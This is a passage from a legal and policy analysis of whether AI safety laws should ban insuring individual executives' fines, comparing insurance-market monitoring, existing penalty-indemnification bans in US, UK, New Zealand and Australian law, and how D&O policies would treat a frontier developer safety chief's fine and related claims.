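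Trout also points to nuclear power. By the 1970s, nuclear insurers estimated that a serious accident would happen about once in every 400 years of reactor operation, while a government report put it at once in 20,000. The insurers were much closer, despite having very little data. CSIS warns against taking the comparison too far, because America's roughly one hundred commercial reactors are in known places and answer to a single regulator. A faulty AI model could cause losses at thousands of businesses at once. Still, there are fewer frontier developers than reactors, so an insurer could inspect each of them closely if it had enough money at stake.

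CSIS gives cyber insurers more credit than Schwarcz and Wolff do, arguing that insurers' requirements largely determined what corporate cybersecurity looked like while Congress passed only narrow laws. But it also says that the market took about 20 years to mature and never developed a reliable way to verify what customers told insurers. Both views can be right, because insurers can get many companies to adopt a simple measure but struggle to check whether a company has used it well. They would probably have the same trouble checking a safety chief's report.

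Many insurers are trying to avoid AI risks instead of managing them. CSIS describes this as regulating "by withdrawal", since companies may avoid activities they can't insure. A survey of 144 people in the Lloyd's of London insurance market found that their views on AI risk were based mostly on opinion rather than data. CSIS therefore wants a national AI incident database and independent, government-licensed organisations to check companies' safeguards. These would help insurers, but insurers would be relying on others for much of the inspecting.

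Some writers expect the market to recover. Riedenstein (2025), in *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, suggests that companies may adopt stronger safety standards to persuade insurers to cover them again. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, predict that AI insurance will grow as cyber insurance did. The American cyber insurance market is now worth $16.6 billion, but its growth doesn't show whether it has made anyone safer. Insurers could build a large and profitable market by setting each premium based only on the customer's size.

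Frontier developers can also do without much insurance. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, according to CSIS, which is small compared with the claims against it. Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026) reports that Anthropic is paying part of a $1.5 billion settlement with its own money. A developer that pays for its own losses has a direct reason to avoid them, but no outside insurer inspects its work. The same is true of a developer that insures itself through a captive, an insurer it owns.

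Insurance also depends on liability, as Weil and Arnold (2025) told the group advising California on frontier AI, in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*. They thought insurance could encourage developers to measure their risks and adopt better safeguards. But a developer that doesn't expect to pay for harm has no reason to insure against it. Even if the state made the developer buy a policy, the premium would not reflect the harm the developer might cause. For example, an insurer that covered only SB 53's fine for a false report would lose little from a disaster whose cause the report had concealed.

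Both sides of the dispute see value in SB 53's reporting rules. Schwarcz and Wolff, like Trout, want governments to make developers disclose more about their risks and safeguards, partly to give insurers better data.

### Would a ban lose any useful monitoring?

A ban on insuring individual penalties would probably reduce useful monitoring very little, as long as insurers could still cover the company's own liability. D&O insurers do little monitoring now, and covering an executive's fine gives them only a small reason to do more.

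Suppose an insurer covers the safety chief for a possible $1 million fine and her employer for up to $300 million of harm. The insurer could pay $200,000 for an independent audit of the company's tests. The audit would cut the chance of the fine from 10% to 4%, and the chance of a claim for the full $300 million from 0.2% to 0.1%. This would reduce the insurer's average payout by $60,000 for the fine and $300,000 for the company's liability.

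If a ban stopped the insurer from covering the fine, the audit would still save the insurer $300,000 on the company's liability, so the insurer would still pay for it. The ban would change that decision only if the audit cost between $300,000 and $360,000. But an insurer that covered only the fine would not pay even $200,000 for an audit, because it would save only $60,000.

In practice, the two risks may be in separate policies from different insurers. The D&O insurer would then have less reason to pay for the audit, with or without a ban. It would still have some reason to care about the safety chief's honesty, because a false report could lead to a shareholder lawsuit that costs much more than her fine. If the ban allowed cover for defence costs, the insurer would also save legal fees whenever it prevented a case.

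A ban could help the company's insurer monitor it. Insurers that can't inspect a model have to rely partly on what its developer reports. If the safety chief has to pay her own fine for a false report, she has more reason to check her reports, and the insurer gets better information for setting the company's premium.

The case for a ban is less clear if the company has no other outside insurer, because the D&O insurer might then be the only outsider that loses money when a safety report is false. But a ban would remove a useful check only if that insurer reviewed the reports, and the evidence suggests it probably wouldn't. A legislature could instead require an outside check directly. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would make the largest developers hire licensed auditors.

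A specialist insurer might do better by offering to cover safety officers' fines only if its own engineers reviewed each report before anyone signed it. This would largely solve the observation problem Shavell identified, but a ban would prevent it. The developer could still hire the same engineers, and a safety chief who had to pay her own fines would have good reason to insist on it. But the reviewers might be less thorough because they would no longer lose $1 million if they missed something.

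An overly broad ban could do much more damage. If it also stopped insurers from covering the developer's liability for harm, the insurer in the example would lose its $300,000 incentive to pay for the audit. Section 7(c) of the ARCH Act might bar that coverage if a court read it literally.

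## How do existing bans in banking, anti-bribery and workplace safety law work?

Legislatures and regulators have written bans on covering individuals' penalties into bribery, banking, pension and workplace safety law. The bans differ mainly in whom they prohibit from paying the penalty. The American anti-bribery law prohibits only the employer from paying. New Zealand's workplace safety law prohibits both employers and insurers, and also makes it an offence for the fined person to accept the money.

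### Bribery

The U.S. Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA) of 1977 bans companies and their staff from bribing foreign officials. Under the U.S. Code (2022), an officer or employee of a company with securities on American markets who wilfully breaks this rule faces a fine of up to $100,000, up to five years in prison, or both. The SEC can also seek a civil penalty of up to $10,000. The company may not pay the person's fine, "directly or indirectly".

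If Congress copied that sentence into an AI safety law, the safety chief's employer could not pay her $1 million fine, even if her mistake was honest. Her contract would not help, because a federal ban overrides Delaware's permission to indemnify her. The word "indirectly" would probably also rule out a bonus meant to cover the fine.

But the clause mentions only payments by the company. She could buy her own insurance. If the company pays the premiums on a D&O policy, it is unclear whether that counts as paying the fine "indirectly". The company can still pay her lawyers, since the clause covers only fines.

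The clause bans payment of a "fine", but the paragraph it refers to uses "fine" for the criminal punishment and "civil penalty" for the SEC's version, so a company could argue that it may pay the civil one. Most penalties in AI bills are civil, so a drafter would need to name both kinds. The clause also includes no penalty for a company that pays anyway and no reason for the ban.

The U.S. Code's *Prohibited foreign trade practices by domestic concerns* extends the bribery rule beyond listed companies to other American businesses, which would include a privately owned AI developer. Another section covers most remaining people and companies and repeats the payment ban.

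An earlier version of the U.S. Code had the same ban, but prosecutors could punish ordinary employees only after a finding that the company itself had broken the bribery rule. Congress later dropped that condition.

### American banks

The bank rule is stricter because it can also apply to legal costs. Part 359 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2023) covers every bank with federally insured deposits, along with its subsidiaries and holding companies. Its limits on indemnification apply regardless of the bank's financial health, while its limits on "golden parachutes" (large payments to departing executives) are aimed mainly at troubled banks.

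The banking ban takes effect when a federal banking agency brings a case against a director, officer or employee and wins an order, such as one imposing a civil money penalty or removing the person from office, or settles on similar terms. The bank then cannot pay the penalty or the person's costs in that case. The Code of Federal Regulations (2005) defines forbidden payments to include any agreement to make one, so a bank also can't promise in advance to pay a penalty.

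The law firm Hunton quotes the statute behind the rule as covering "any liability or legal expense" in such a case. It applies both to penalties and to orders that require a person to put right what she did. Those orders can include restitution, so the rule can cover payments that resemble disgorgement.

Suppose the safety chief worked for a bank, and a banking agency fined her $1 million after a case that cost $600,000 in legal fees. Her employer could pay neither sum once the order was final. But it could pay her lawyers during the case if the board concluded that she had acted in good faith and she promised to repay the money if she lost. This is close to the compromise suggested for AI laws in the first section.

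A bank may buy insurance that covers legal expenses but not the penalty, which makes the rule less harsh than it looks. With a good policy, a banker facing a $1 million penalty would still owe the full amount but might have no legal fees to pay.

Some banks apparently thought they could insure the penalty too. In October 2013 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many banks, sent banks a letter titled *Director and Officer Liability Insurance Policies, Exclusions, and Indemnification*. It warned that insurers were adding exclusions to these policies that could leave directors and officers exposed in civil lawsuits, and it told boards to read their policies carefully. It also reminded banks that they may not buy insurance against civil money penalties, a step The D&O Diary called unusual.

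The ban applies even if the officers repay the bank for that part of the premium, according to Mondaq's *FDIC Re-Asserts Prohibition Against Banks Buying Civil Money Penalties Insurance*. Even an officer who paid the full price would have less reason to avoid the penalty, and a complete ban saves examiners from having to check whether the bank charged her a fair price. But the rule binds banks, not insurers, so it does not by itself stop an officer from buying a separate policy.

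### British financial firms

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which licenses and supervises financial firms, closed that gap by applying its ban to insurers too. According to its handbook, the ban exists because the FCA wants whoever receives a penalty to pay it themselves.

The FCA forbids a firm from paying a penalty the FCA has imposed on a present or former employee, director or partner. The ban also covers people at affiliated companies, so one licensed company in a group can't pay for another's staff. The rule exempts sole traders, who would otherwise be unable to pay their own fines.

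A separate rule bars firms from entering into, arranging, claiming on or paying out under an insurance contract that covers an FCA penalty. British insurers and brokers are generally licensed firms too, so the rule binds them as well as the company that buys the policy. A further provision extends it to the Lloyd's of London market. If the safety chief worked for a British bank, she could not avoid the ban by buying her own policy unless she found an insurer outside the FCA's reach.

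Under the ban, insurance may still pay the costs of fighting an FCA case and any costs the person has to pay the FCA, according to the FCA's *Payment of financial penalties* (2024).

The insurance rule dates from January 2004. Financial Regulation International's *FSA Rule Changes Bar Insurance Against Regulatory Fines* explains that the Financial Services Authority, the FCA's predecessor, proposed the rule after a law passed in 2000 broadened its powers to impose fines. The ban on payment by employers has had its present wording since January 2017.

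Both rules apply only to the FCA's own penalties. If a different British regulator fined a bank's safety chief under an AI law, the bank could pay the fine without breaking either rule. The rules probably cover disgorgement as well as punishment, because the FCA usually starts its calculation of a penalty with the profit the person made from the breach.

### Pension trustees

Section 256 of Britain's *Pensions Act 2004* restricts the use of a pension scheme's assets, which trustees look after on behalf of its members. No one may use those assets to reimburse a trustee for a criminal fine or certain civil penalties, or to buy insurance against such fines or penalties.

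The section gives no reason, but its main effect is to protect members' pensions. It does much less to deter trustees, because the employer that sponsors the scheme can pay their fines or buy the insurance. The trade magazine StrategicRISK reports that most trustee policies cover civil fines and penalties, subject to a condition about the premium, presumably that it doesn't come from the scheme.

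An AI law that copied this approach would do little. It might stop a developer from paying the safety chief's $1 million from a fund set aside for victims, but the developer could still pay it from another account.

Although the ban is narrow, trustees who do not take reasonable steps to prevent a forbidden payment can owe a civil penalty. A trustee who knowingly accepts such a payment without taking reasonable steps to avoid it commits a crime.

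The Act lists the penalties its ban covers, so it must be amended to cover new ones. The original version listed two provisions under which a trustee could owe a civil penalty, and Part 5 of the Act, *Occupational and personal pension schemes*, now lists nine. Parliament had to pass a separate law, the *Pensions Dashboards (Prohibition of Indemnification) Act 2023*, to add penalties connected with pensions dashboards, which let people see all their pensions in one place. AI laws change quickly, so a ban covering every penalty under the law would be easier to maintain.

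### New Zealand's workplace safety law

New Zealand makes it a separate offence to pay someone else's safety fine. Section 29 of its Health and Safety at Work Act 2015 makes insurance against such fines void. According to Boland's (2018) Australian report, *Review of the model Work Health and Safety laws*, it is also an offence to offer or enter into such a policy, or to offer, give or receive an indemnity for such a fine. The maximum fine for these offences is NZ$50,000 for an individual and NZ$250,000 for a company, according to the Civil Aviation Authority of New Zealand's *Insurance*.

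The ban also covers infringement fees, which are small fixed fines that a regulator can impose without a trial. It stops companies as well as individuals from insuring against their fines, so it is broader than a ban on insuring individual penalties.

The idea predates 2015. By 2007, New Zealand's *Health and Safety in Employment Act 1992* had a section headed "Insurance against fines unlawful and of no effect".

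New Zealanders can still insure their legal costs and any reparation (compensation that a court orders an offender to pay to victims), as PlaceMakers' *Can I get insurance for breaching H&S law* told builders. That cover has been enough to sustain a market. *What is Statutory Liability insurance and why do I need it?* (2023), by the law firm Fee Langstone, describes policies that cover unintentional breaches of various laws. They usually pay for the defence and for reparation, and for fines only where the law allows it.

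### A death in Adelaide

Much of the Australian argument about these bans goes back to a death on an Adelaide building site in July 2010. A crane was lifting a steel beam, 14 metres long and weighing 1.8 tonnes, into the roof of a desalination plant when the beam tilted. Brett Fritsch, a 35-year-old rigger, stood beneath it to pull the high end down with a rope. The fabric sling holding the beam snapped, and the beam fell on his head and killed him. It also struck the platform of a second worker, who jumped clear. Nobody had assessed the risks of the lift or written a safe procedure for it.

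South Australia charged both the worker's employer, Ferro Con, and its only director, Paolo Maione, who pleaded guilty. In June 2013 the court fined each of them A$200,000, as SafetyAtWorkBlog's *Insurance over OHS prosecution hits the deterrence effect* (2013) reported. Ferro Con had an insurance policy that covered its director's criminal fines. The company was in liquidation, so Maione paid the A$10,000 excess himself, which was 5% of his fine. The policy did not cover compensation for victims.

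The magistrate, Stephen Lieschke, wrote angrily that this had undermined the court's power to deter Maione and others. The message to employers, he wrote, was that with such insurance "there is little need to fear the consequences of very serious offending". Maione had not even said he had given up similar insurance for his current businesses.

Lieschke refused to reduce the fines for the early guilty pleas and expressions of remorse, because someone who had arranged to avoid most of his punishment had not really accepted it. But he could not treat the insurance as a reason to increase the fines, according to Holding Redlich's *Indemnifying against WHS penalties* (2013). He also had no jurisdiction to decide whether the policy was valid.

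Losing the discount probably cost Maione very little, because he owed a A$10,000 excess whether the fine was A$120,000 or A$200,000, and the insurer would bear the difference. The court also ordered him to publish notices of the conviction in newspapers, a punishment no insurer could bear for him.

SafetyAtWorkBlog reported that the insurer paid, but three months later Holding Redlich thought it unclear whether the insurer would go ahead after the magistrate's criticism. Lieschke's objection holds whether or not the insurer paid, because Maione expected it to pay and acted accordingly.

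The case surprised many Australian lawyers, who had assumed that courts would not enforce insurance against criminal fines. But a court considers the question only if someone raises it. The legal scholar Neil Foster pointed out that the dispute would have to be between the insurer and the director, and neither wants the policy declared invalid. Graham Dent, another commenter on the case, suggested that an insurer may pay a claim it could legally refuse, because refusing would make the product hard to sell.

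### The Boland review

Australia's states and territories make their own workplace safety laws, but most follow a national model. In 2018 Marie Boland led the first review of that model. She asked regulators, unions and employers about insurance against fines, among other things.

Some regulators told Boland that they knew of offenders whose insurers had paid their fines. Others had not seen it happen, and one noted that an offender would not necessarily tell the regulator. A motor trade association described how a salesman had visited a small country mechanic, told the owner that the business was breaking safety law, and sold the owner a three-year policy for A$15,000. The owner cancelled the policy on the association's advice. The association then audited the business's safety and found that it was complying with the law.

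Most of the people Boland consulted opposed the insurance. Their main objection was moral hazard, and Comcare, a federal safety regulator, also thought the insurance went against the purpose of a penalty. But the Australian Institute of Company Directors argued that insurers can help their customers prevent accidents, and that the case against insuring a fine depends on the insured person being to blame. The second argument matters for AI laws too, because the safety chief who followed her lawyers' advice about an emergency order had done little wrong.

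Boland found that existing law did not settle whether these policies were valid. Australian courts had been willing to enforce them for offences that did not involve deliberate or dishonest conduct, a limit similar to Delaware's good-faith condition.

Boland recommended a ban like New Zealand's, which would make it an offence to buy insurance against fines, to provide such insurance or an indemnity, or to benefit from either. A Senate committee had wanted to ban insurance for legal costs as well, but she rejected that. She also considered letting courts order people to pay their fines personally, but preferred the New Zealand approach because it had so much support.

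### What the Australian governments knew

Safe Work Australia, the national body that maintains the model law, then assessed the proposal. Its *Decision RIS* (2021) recorded that 48 submissions discussed the proposal, of which 31 supported a ban and 10 supported no change. No insurance company made a submission, even though the ban would close one of the industry's markets.

The assessment included a survey of 200 members of an employers' group, the Australian Chamber. About 30% said they had insurance for liabilities under statutes, 8% believed their insurance didn't cover safety liabilities, and 62% did not know. This weakens the moral-hazard argument a little, since a manager can't take less care because of a policy she doesn't know she has. Maione, however, clearly knew about his. Executives at frontier developers are probably more familiar with D&O insurance, and may negotiate over it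 before they take the job.

Safe Work Australia recommended the ban while admitting that it could not measure the benefit. It did not know how many people had the insurance or how often insurers paid. It also could find no empirical data showing that a ban improves safety, even though New Zealand had banned such insurance years earlier.

It did expect some businesses to comply more carefully once they had to pay their own fines. It also relied on the principle that nobody should be able to claim on insurance after exposing someone else to a risk of death or serious injury. A legislature that accepts this principle can justify a ban without proving that it prevents accidents.

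One regulator was concerned that, unless people had to disclose their insurance, it would have to discover that a policy or indemnity existed before it could enforce the ban. Safe Work Australia expected the ban to work mostly without prosecutions, because insurers would know about it and stop selling the policies. That is plausible for insurance, which insurers have to advertise, but less so for a company's private promise to reimburse its director.

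### The Australian bans

New South Wales acted before the national process finished. The NSW Government's *Better Regulation Statement* (2019) considered making the insurance contracts void without punishing anyone, but rejected this because neither party would have reason to tell a regulator or a court about the contract. The model law already voided attempts to contract out of its duties, yet offenders had kept using insurance.

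The state therefore made it an offence, from June 2020, to enter into, provide or benefit from insurance or an indemnity for a safety penalty. King & Wood Mallesons' *NSW work health and safety insurance amendments* explains that this is a strict liability offence, so prosecutors need not prove that anyone intended to break the law. A person who enters into such a contract has a defence if they can show a reasonable excuse, but a person who provides or benefits from the cover does not. The maximum fine for providing or benefiting from the cover is A$250,000 for a company and A$50,000 for an individual.

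According to Hall & Wilcox, officers can also be liable if they assist, persuade or conspire with others to break the ban, or are otherwise knowingly involved. A director who voted to reimburse a colleague's fine could therefore be fined herself. The ban would stop the company from paying her fine too, since it would also be a penalty under the safety law.

The model law adopted similar provisions in 2022 but left people free to insure their legal costs, according to the insurance broker Gow-Gates' *Changes to WHS legislation and the role of Statutory Liability*. Berkley Insurance Australia's *Prohibition on Insuring WHS Fines* (2025) reports that Western Australia banned insurance for workplace safety fines in March 2022, followed by Victoria in September 2022, the Australian Capital Territory in July 2023 and Queensland in September 2024. South Australia, where Fritsch died, still had no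 ban in January 2025 but was reviewing the question, as were Tasmania and the Northern Territory.

Workplace safety bans vary between Australian states. In Western Australia, paying or receiving an indemnity for a fine is an offence even without a policy or prior agreement, and an individual can be fined A$51,000 for it, according to the Insurance Commission of Western Australia's *Work Health and Safety Act 2020* (2022). Victoria's law also voids the prohibited contract terms. Queensland's ban extends to penalties under a separate law on recreational diving and similar activities, according to WorkSafe Queensland's *Prohibition on insurance covering work health and safety penalties*.

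These staggered dates could help researchers find out whether the bans work, for example by comparing injuries in New South Wales and South Australia before and after 2020. But the same reforms in New South Wales also made the most serious safety offence easier to prosecute, by extending it to cover gross negligence as well as recklessness. If injuries fell, it would be hard to tell which change was responsible.

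### The designs compared

| Ban | Who may not pay | What they may not pay | What they may still pay | Penalty for paying anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCPA (U.S.) | The employer | Fines for bribery; civil penalties are less clear | Legal costs | None in the clause itself |
| Part 359 (U.S. banks) | Banks and their holding companies | Penalties and judgments, plus legal costs if the person loses | Insurance for legal costs | Action by banking regulators |
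| GEN 6.1 (UK financial firms) | Employers and insurers that the FCA licenses | FCA penalties | Insurance for legal costs | Action by the FCA |
| Pensions Act, section 256 (UK) | The pension scheme | Criminal fines and listed civil penalties | Legal costs | Civil penalties for trustees; criminal liability for knowingly accepting the money |
| Section 29 (New Zealand) | Employers, insurers and others | Safety fines and infringement fees | Legal costs and victims' compensation | Up to NZ$250,000 for a company and NZ$50,000 for an individual |
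| Section 272A (New South Wales) | Employers, insurers and others | Safety penalties | Legal costs | Up to A$250,000 for a company and A$50,000 for an individual |

### What an AI law could copy

The New Zealand and Australian approach would be the easiest to transfer to AI law. It makes each payment an offence, so it requires a prosecutor but not a regulator that licenses AI developers. An AI law could forbid employers and insurers to pay the safety chief's fine, forbid her to accept the money, and let the state's Attorney General enforce these bans. It could also protect payments for legal costs, as all the existing bans do in some form.

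The American bank rule and the FCA's rules would be harder to copy because they rely on supervision. A bank's regulator can examine its records, including its insurance policies and executive contracts, and the bank has to stay on good terms with the regulator to remain in business. SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not require a developer to have a licence. If a developer secretly reimbursed its safety chief, the Attorney General might never find out. Australia's safety inspectors can enter workplaces and demand documents, but a regulator there still worried that the contracts would be hard to find.

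Insurers, however, already need licences and are regulated by American states, so a state AI law could direct the insurance regulator to stop them from covering individual penalties. New York is especially well placed to do this because the RAISE Act's new office is part of the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises insurers. The same department could collect developers' filings and check whether insurers were selling the forbidden cover. New York's treatment of insurance would then be fairly close to the FCA's, but this would not stop employers from reimbursing penalties.

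A legislature would also need larger penalties than those in New Zealand and New South Wales. A fine of A$250,000 might deter a construction company, but a frontier developer could treat it as an extra expense on top of the safety chief's $1 million. Setting the penalty at several times the forbidden payment would avoid this. The New South Wales rule on officers may matter more, because directors who approve a payment would risk fines that the company could not cover.

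The drafter would have to decide whether the ban covers promises companies have already made. Safe Work Australia raised this question about existing insurance policies, which usually expire within a few years, but an indemnification contract like Marc Hermelin's can outlast the job. If the ban applied only to new contracts, a safety chief hired the year before it took effect could still claim her $1 million a decade later. The SEC avoided this problem in Rule 10D-1 by overriding existing agreements, and an AI law could do the same for any violation after the ban began.

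## What would a directors' and officers' policy still pay?

Under most bans, a D&O policy could still pay for the safety chief's lawyers and for a settlement with shareholders. The ban would stop it only from paying the fine, and many policies already exclude fines. A ban on insurance would matter most for a type of Side A policy that pays fines for honest mistakes.

Two published forms show how much policies differ. The insurer Arch still publishes the 2012 wording of its standard primary policy, the one that pays first. Coaction Specialty's *Coaction Collaborator Excess Side-A DIC Declarations* (2023) introduces a policy that covers only individuals. This difference-in-conditions (DIC) policy adds to the limits of the policies beneath it and can also "drop down" to pay losses that those policies don't. It drops down only when the employer can't pay, refuses to, or has not paid within 45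 days.

Suppose the safety chief is an officer who failed to check her report. A regulator fines her $1 million, and defending that case costs $600,000. People injured by the model sue her for $30 million. Shareholders sue her on the company's behalf, and she settles for $20 million. The table shows how the two forms would treat these sums, up to each policy's limit.

| What she owes | Primary policy (Arch) | Side A DIC policy (Coaction) | Effect of a ban on insuring fines |
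|---|---|---|---|
| $600,000 for lawyers | Pays most of it | Pays if nobody else does | None |
| $1 million civil fine | Pays nothing | Pays if nobody else does | The DIC policy pays nothing |
| $30 million to injured people | Pays nothing | Pays if nobody else does | None |
| $20 million to settle with shareholders | Pays | Pays what the primary policy doesn't | None |

### Does the policy cover her?

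Arch's form covers directors, officers and in-house lawyers when a regulator brings a case against them. It covers other employees only for securities claims, which include suits by shareholders on the company's behalf. A safety chief who was not an officer would therefore be covered if shareholders sued her over a report, but not if a regulator brought a case against her over the same report.

Coaction's longer list of executives includes risk managers, human resources directors and people in equivalent roles. Other employees are covered only while someone on the list faces the same claim. A safety chief might count as the equivalent of a risk manager, but the *Altigen* ruling showed how easily a new kind of job can fall outside an old list. She would be wise to have the insurer name her role in the policy.

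### The investigation

The case might begin with a letter from the regulator asking the safety chief for an interview. Arch would pay for a lawyer to prepare her and attend with her, but not for finding and handing over documents, which could be expensive if the regulator wants months of test logs. Arch also doesn't pay for work done before it receives notice of the request, or for routine audits and inspections. If the regulator reviewed every developer's safety reports each year, the safety chief's employer would pay for her part in the review.

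Arch's cover broadens to her defence costs in general once the regulator names her in writing as a target and sends her a subpoena or a formal order of investigation.

Telling the insurer early often helps. Clifford Chance's *Claiming under Directors and Officers' Insurance* (2024) advises companies to report anything that suggests a future claim, such as a law firm's announcement that it is looking into a class action. Under Arch's form, if a company gives a detailed warning, any later claim arising from the same conduct is treated as made on the date of that warning. Suppose the developer warns its insurer about the false report in December, and its next policy, which starts in January, excludes AI. If the regulator charges the safety chief in March, the claim still falls under the old policy.

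But the company may not want to describe her conduct to an insurer while the investigation is confidential. Clifford Chance suggests checking whether the policy lets the company limit what it discloses.

### The charge and the legal bills

A formal charge or lawsuit counts as a claim under Arch's form if it concerns a "wrongful act", which includes a misstatement, neglect or breach of duty in the person's job. A false safety report easily fits that definition.

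Arch then advances her legal costs above the retention, the amount the company must pay itself. If the retention is $250,000, the company pays that much of her $600,000 bill and Arch pays the other $350,000. If the company refuses to pay its part, or doesn't pay within 60 days of her request, Arch pays that too and recovers it from the company. Legal costs reduce the amount left for settlements.

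She would have to repay the insurer if the costs turned out not to be covered. But Arch's exclusions for fraud and wilful violations do not apply to defence costs, so she could keep the money even if a court finally found that she had lied. In that respect the policy is more generous than advancement by her employer, which she would have to repay if she had acted in bad faith.

The bans in the previous section would change none of this, since even the American bank rule lets banks insure legal costs.

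### Settling or losing

The safety chief generally needs her insurer's consent before she settles. Coaction makes an exception for plea agreements and deferred prosecution agreements, so the insurer can't delay a deal that might keep her out of prison.

Both policies exclude losses from serious misconduct, but only after a court has established it. Arch's exclusion covers deliberate fraud, deliberate crime and "any willful violation of law". It applies only after a "final non-appealable adjudication" against her, which the insurer can't obtain by suing her over the policy. Coaction's exclusion covers deliberate crime and fraud but doesn't mention other wilful violations, and the finding must come from the original case.

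This condition protects people who settle. If the safety chief knew her report was false but settled before judgment, no court would have made the finding the exclusion requires. Her insurer would still have to pay any compensation she had agreed to, unless another term or rule prevented it. AIG's *Side A Excess (DIC) Policy*, written for the British market, is stricter because a formal written admission also triggers its exclusion. Under a policy like that, a regulator could trigger the exclusion by requiring such an admission in the settlement.

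Conduct exclusions are therefore a poor substitute for a cover ban, even against liars.

### The fine

Arch's policy pays "Loss", which it defines as "Defense Costs, damages, settlements, judgments, and pre- and post-judgment interest", but excludes "fines and penalties imposed by law". A $1 million fine for a false report falls within the exclusion, so this policy would pay the safety chief nothing towards it, with or without a ban. Hiscox's *Management liability* (2015), a British form, likewise excludes civil, regulatory and criminal fines.

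Other insurers offer broader cover. Chubb advertises cover for individuals' civil fines and penalties where the law allows it, and a British form from AIG (2016) expressly covers them. Coaction includes fines for any "unintentional and non-willful violation of law", again only "where insurable". This exception seems to cover only civil fines.

Coaction's policy would probably cover the careless safety chief, because she meant to sign the report but didn't mean to make a false statement. It would probably also cover the chief who broke an emergency order because her lawyers had misread it. If the chief who signed the report had lied in it, the violation would be intentional and the policy would not pay, even without a final judgment, because the limit to unintentional violations is in the definition of Loss, not in the conduct exclusion.

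A ban that only stopped employers from reimbursing the fine would not stop this cover, because the policy pays losses that the company "is not permitted or required to indemnify". The ban would only stop Coaction, the insurer, from recovering the $1 million from her employer afterwards, so Coaction would bear the fine and presumably charge for the risk.

Insurers already cover some individual penalties under the FCPA, which bans only employers from paying them. Arch's policy excludes fines, except civil penalties that individuals owe for non-wilful FCPA violations. Coaction and Chubb cover those penalties too. If Congress copied the FCPA's clause into an AI safety law, insurers could cover the new penalty in the same way.

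### The lawsuits that follow

A fine gives other people a reason to sue. Abrams, who heads claims at a specialist insurer, expects the disclosures that SB 53 requires to become evidence in shareholder suits. If an internal complaint contradicts a safety report, shareholders can argue that the company's leaders misled them or ignored a warning. SB 53 also protects employees who raise concerns, which makes such complaints more likely.

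Investors are already suing over what companies say about AI. The American Bar Association's *AI Washing* (2026) reports that these class actions more than doubled between 2023 and 2024. In June 2025, for example, investors sued the medical company Tempus AI and some of its executives for allegedly exaggerating the company's AI capabilities.

The $20 million settlement in the safety chief's case is typical of what Side A covers, because Delaware law doesn't let her company pay it. Chubb's *Sample Side A Claim Payments* (2020) lists a $25 million payment towards a similar settlement at a communications company, after insider trading and fraudulent accounting. A ban on insuring fines would not affect cover for such settlements.

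Shareholders could use such a suit to pass the company's fine on to her. Suppose California fines the developer $1 million under SB 53 because of her report, and the shareholders claim that sum from her as damages. She would owe the money to her employer as compensation, so her insurer could probably pay it despite a ban on covering individual penalties. A legislature that wanted her to pay such damages herself would have to say so explicitly.

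The injured people's $30 million claim would be harder to insure. Arch's policy excludes claims for bodily injury unless they are securities claims, since companies usually buy general liability insurance for injuries. Coaction's policy has no such exclusion, and the exclusions in the policies beneath it don't apply unless an endorsement adds them. Coaction's policy could therefore pay if her employer had gone bankrupt, though its limit might be far below $30 million.

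Mergers can leave a gap as well. After a takeover, one policy typically covers conduct before the deal and another covers conduct after it. A claim about conduct in both periods can fall outside both policies, as the insurance lawyer David Halbreich explained in Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (2026). If the safety chief signed a false report in May, another company bought the developer in June, and she repeated the statement in July, each insurer might say the other should pay.

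### When no statute says whether a fine is insurable

If a policy covers fines "where insurable", it is largely up to the courts which fines qualify. A court can refuse to enforce a promise to pay a fine if it thinks the cover is against public policy. The outcome depends on which jurisdiction's law applies.

Under section 533 of California's Insurance Code, an insurer is not liable for a loss caused by the insured person's "wilful act", but is still liable if the person was merely negligent. Courts treat this rule as part of every policy, and the parties can't contract out of it. It bars an insurer from paying for a safety chief's deliberate lie, but not from paying her lawyers or covering a false statement she merely failed to check. An insurer might still resist paying a fine for negligence, because California courts refuse to enforce cover for punitive damages and could apply the same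 reasoning to a fine.

The next section of the code, 533.5, is already a narrow cover ban. It stops insurers from paying fines, penalties or restitution in criminal cases, and in cases that the Attorney General or local prosecutors bring under the state's unfair competition and false advertising laws. It also bars insurers from paying to defend such cases, which makes it harsher than most bans. If the safety chief made a misleading public statement and the Attorney General sued her under the unfair competition law, she might have to pay both the penalty and her lawyers herself, unless her employer helped.

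Delaware is much more permissive. In *RSUI Indemnity Company v. Murdock* (2021), its Supreme Court made an insurer pay $10 million towards settlements over a fraud. David Murdock, the chief executive of the food company Dole, had taken the company private after driving down its share price. The court held unanimously that Delaware's public policy did not prevent cover for fraud (Noreuil and Gill, 2021, *Delaware Supreme Court Holds That Fraud Is Insurable Under D&O Policy*). An important reason was Section 145(g), which lets companies insure their directors and officers against "any liability". The policy's fraud exclusion did not apply because the cases had settled before a final judgment.

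*Murdock* concerned compensation for investors, not a fine. A court could distinguish the two because a fine is meant to punish. Still, a state that allows insurance for fraud would have trouble explaining why a careless officer may not insure against a civil fine.

English law is less favourable. The supermarket chain Safeway agreed to a £16.5 million fine for exchanging price information with competitors, then sued the former directors and employees it blamed. In *Safeway Stores Ltd and Others v Twigger and Others* (2010), the Court of Appeal stopped the claim under the illegality rule, which prevents people from recovering the cost of their own unlawful conduct from someone else. The court thought Safeway could not consistently be personally liable to the regulator and deny personal responsibility in a civil court.

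The case was not about insurance, but an insurer could similarly argue that if the safety chief is personally answerable for the false report, she should not be able to make an insurer pay her fine. One judge, Lloyd, also applied the rule to the cost of dealing with the investigation. But British insurers commonly sell cover for legal costs, and the FCA expressly allows it.

CMS reported that *Safeway* remained binding after the UK Supreme Court refused to hear an appeal. But the court's justices disagreed in 2015 about how to interpret it. A year later, in *Patel v Mirza*, the court replaced the older approach to illegality with a more flexible one, under which courts consider, among other things, whether refusing a claim would be proportionate. An officer who made an honest mistake therefore has a better argument than one who lied, though neither could be confident of getting her fine paid.

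### What an express ban would change

Under an express ban, the insurer would not have to show that the safety chief acted wilfully or persuade a court that public policy forbids the cover. Policies such as Coaction's pay fines only where the fines are insurable, so the ban would usually take effect without any change to their wording.

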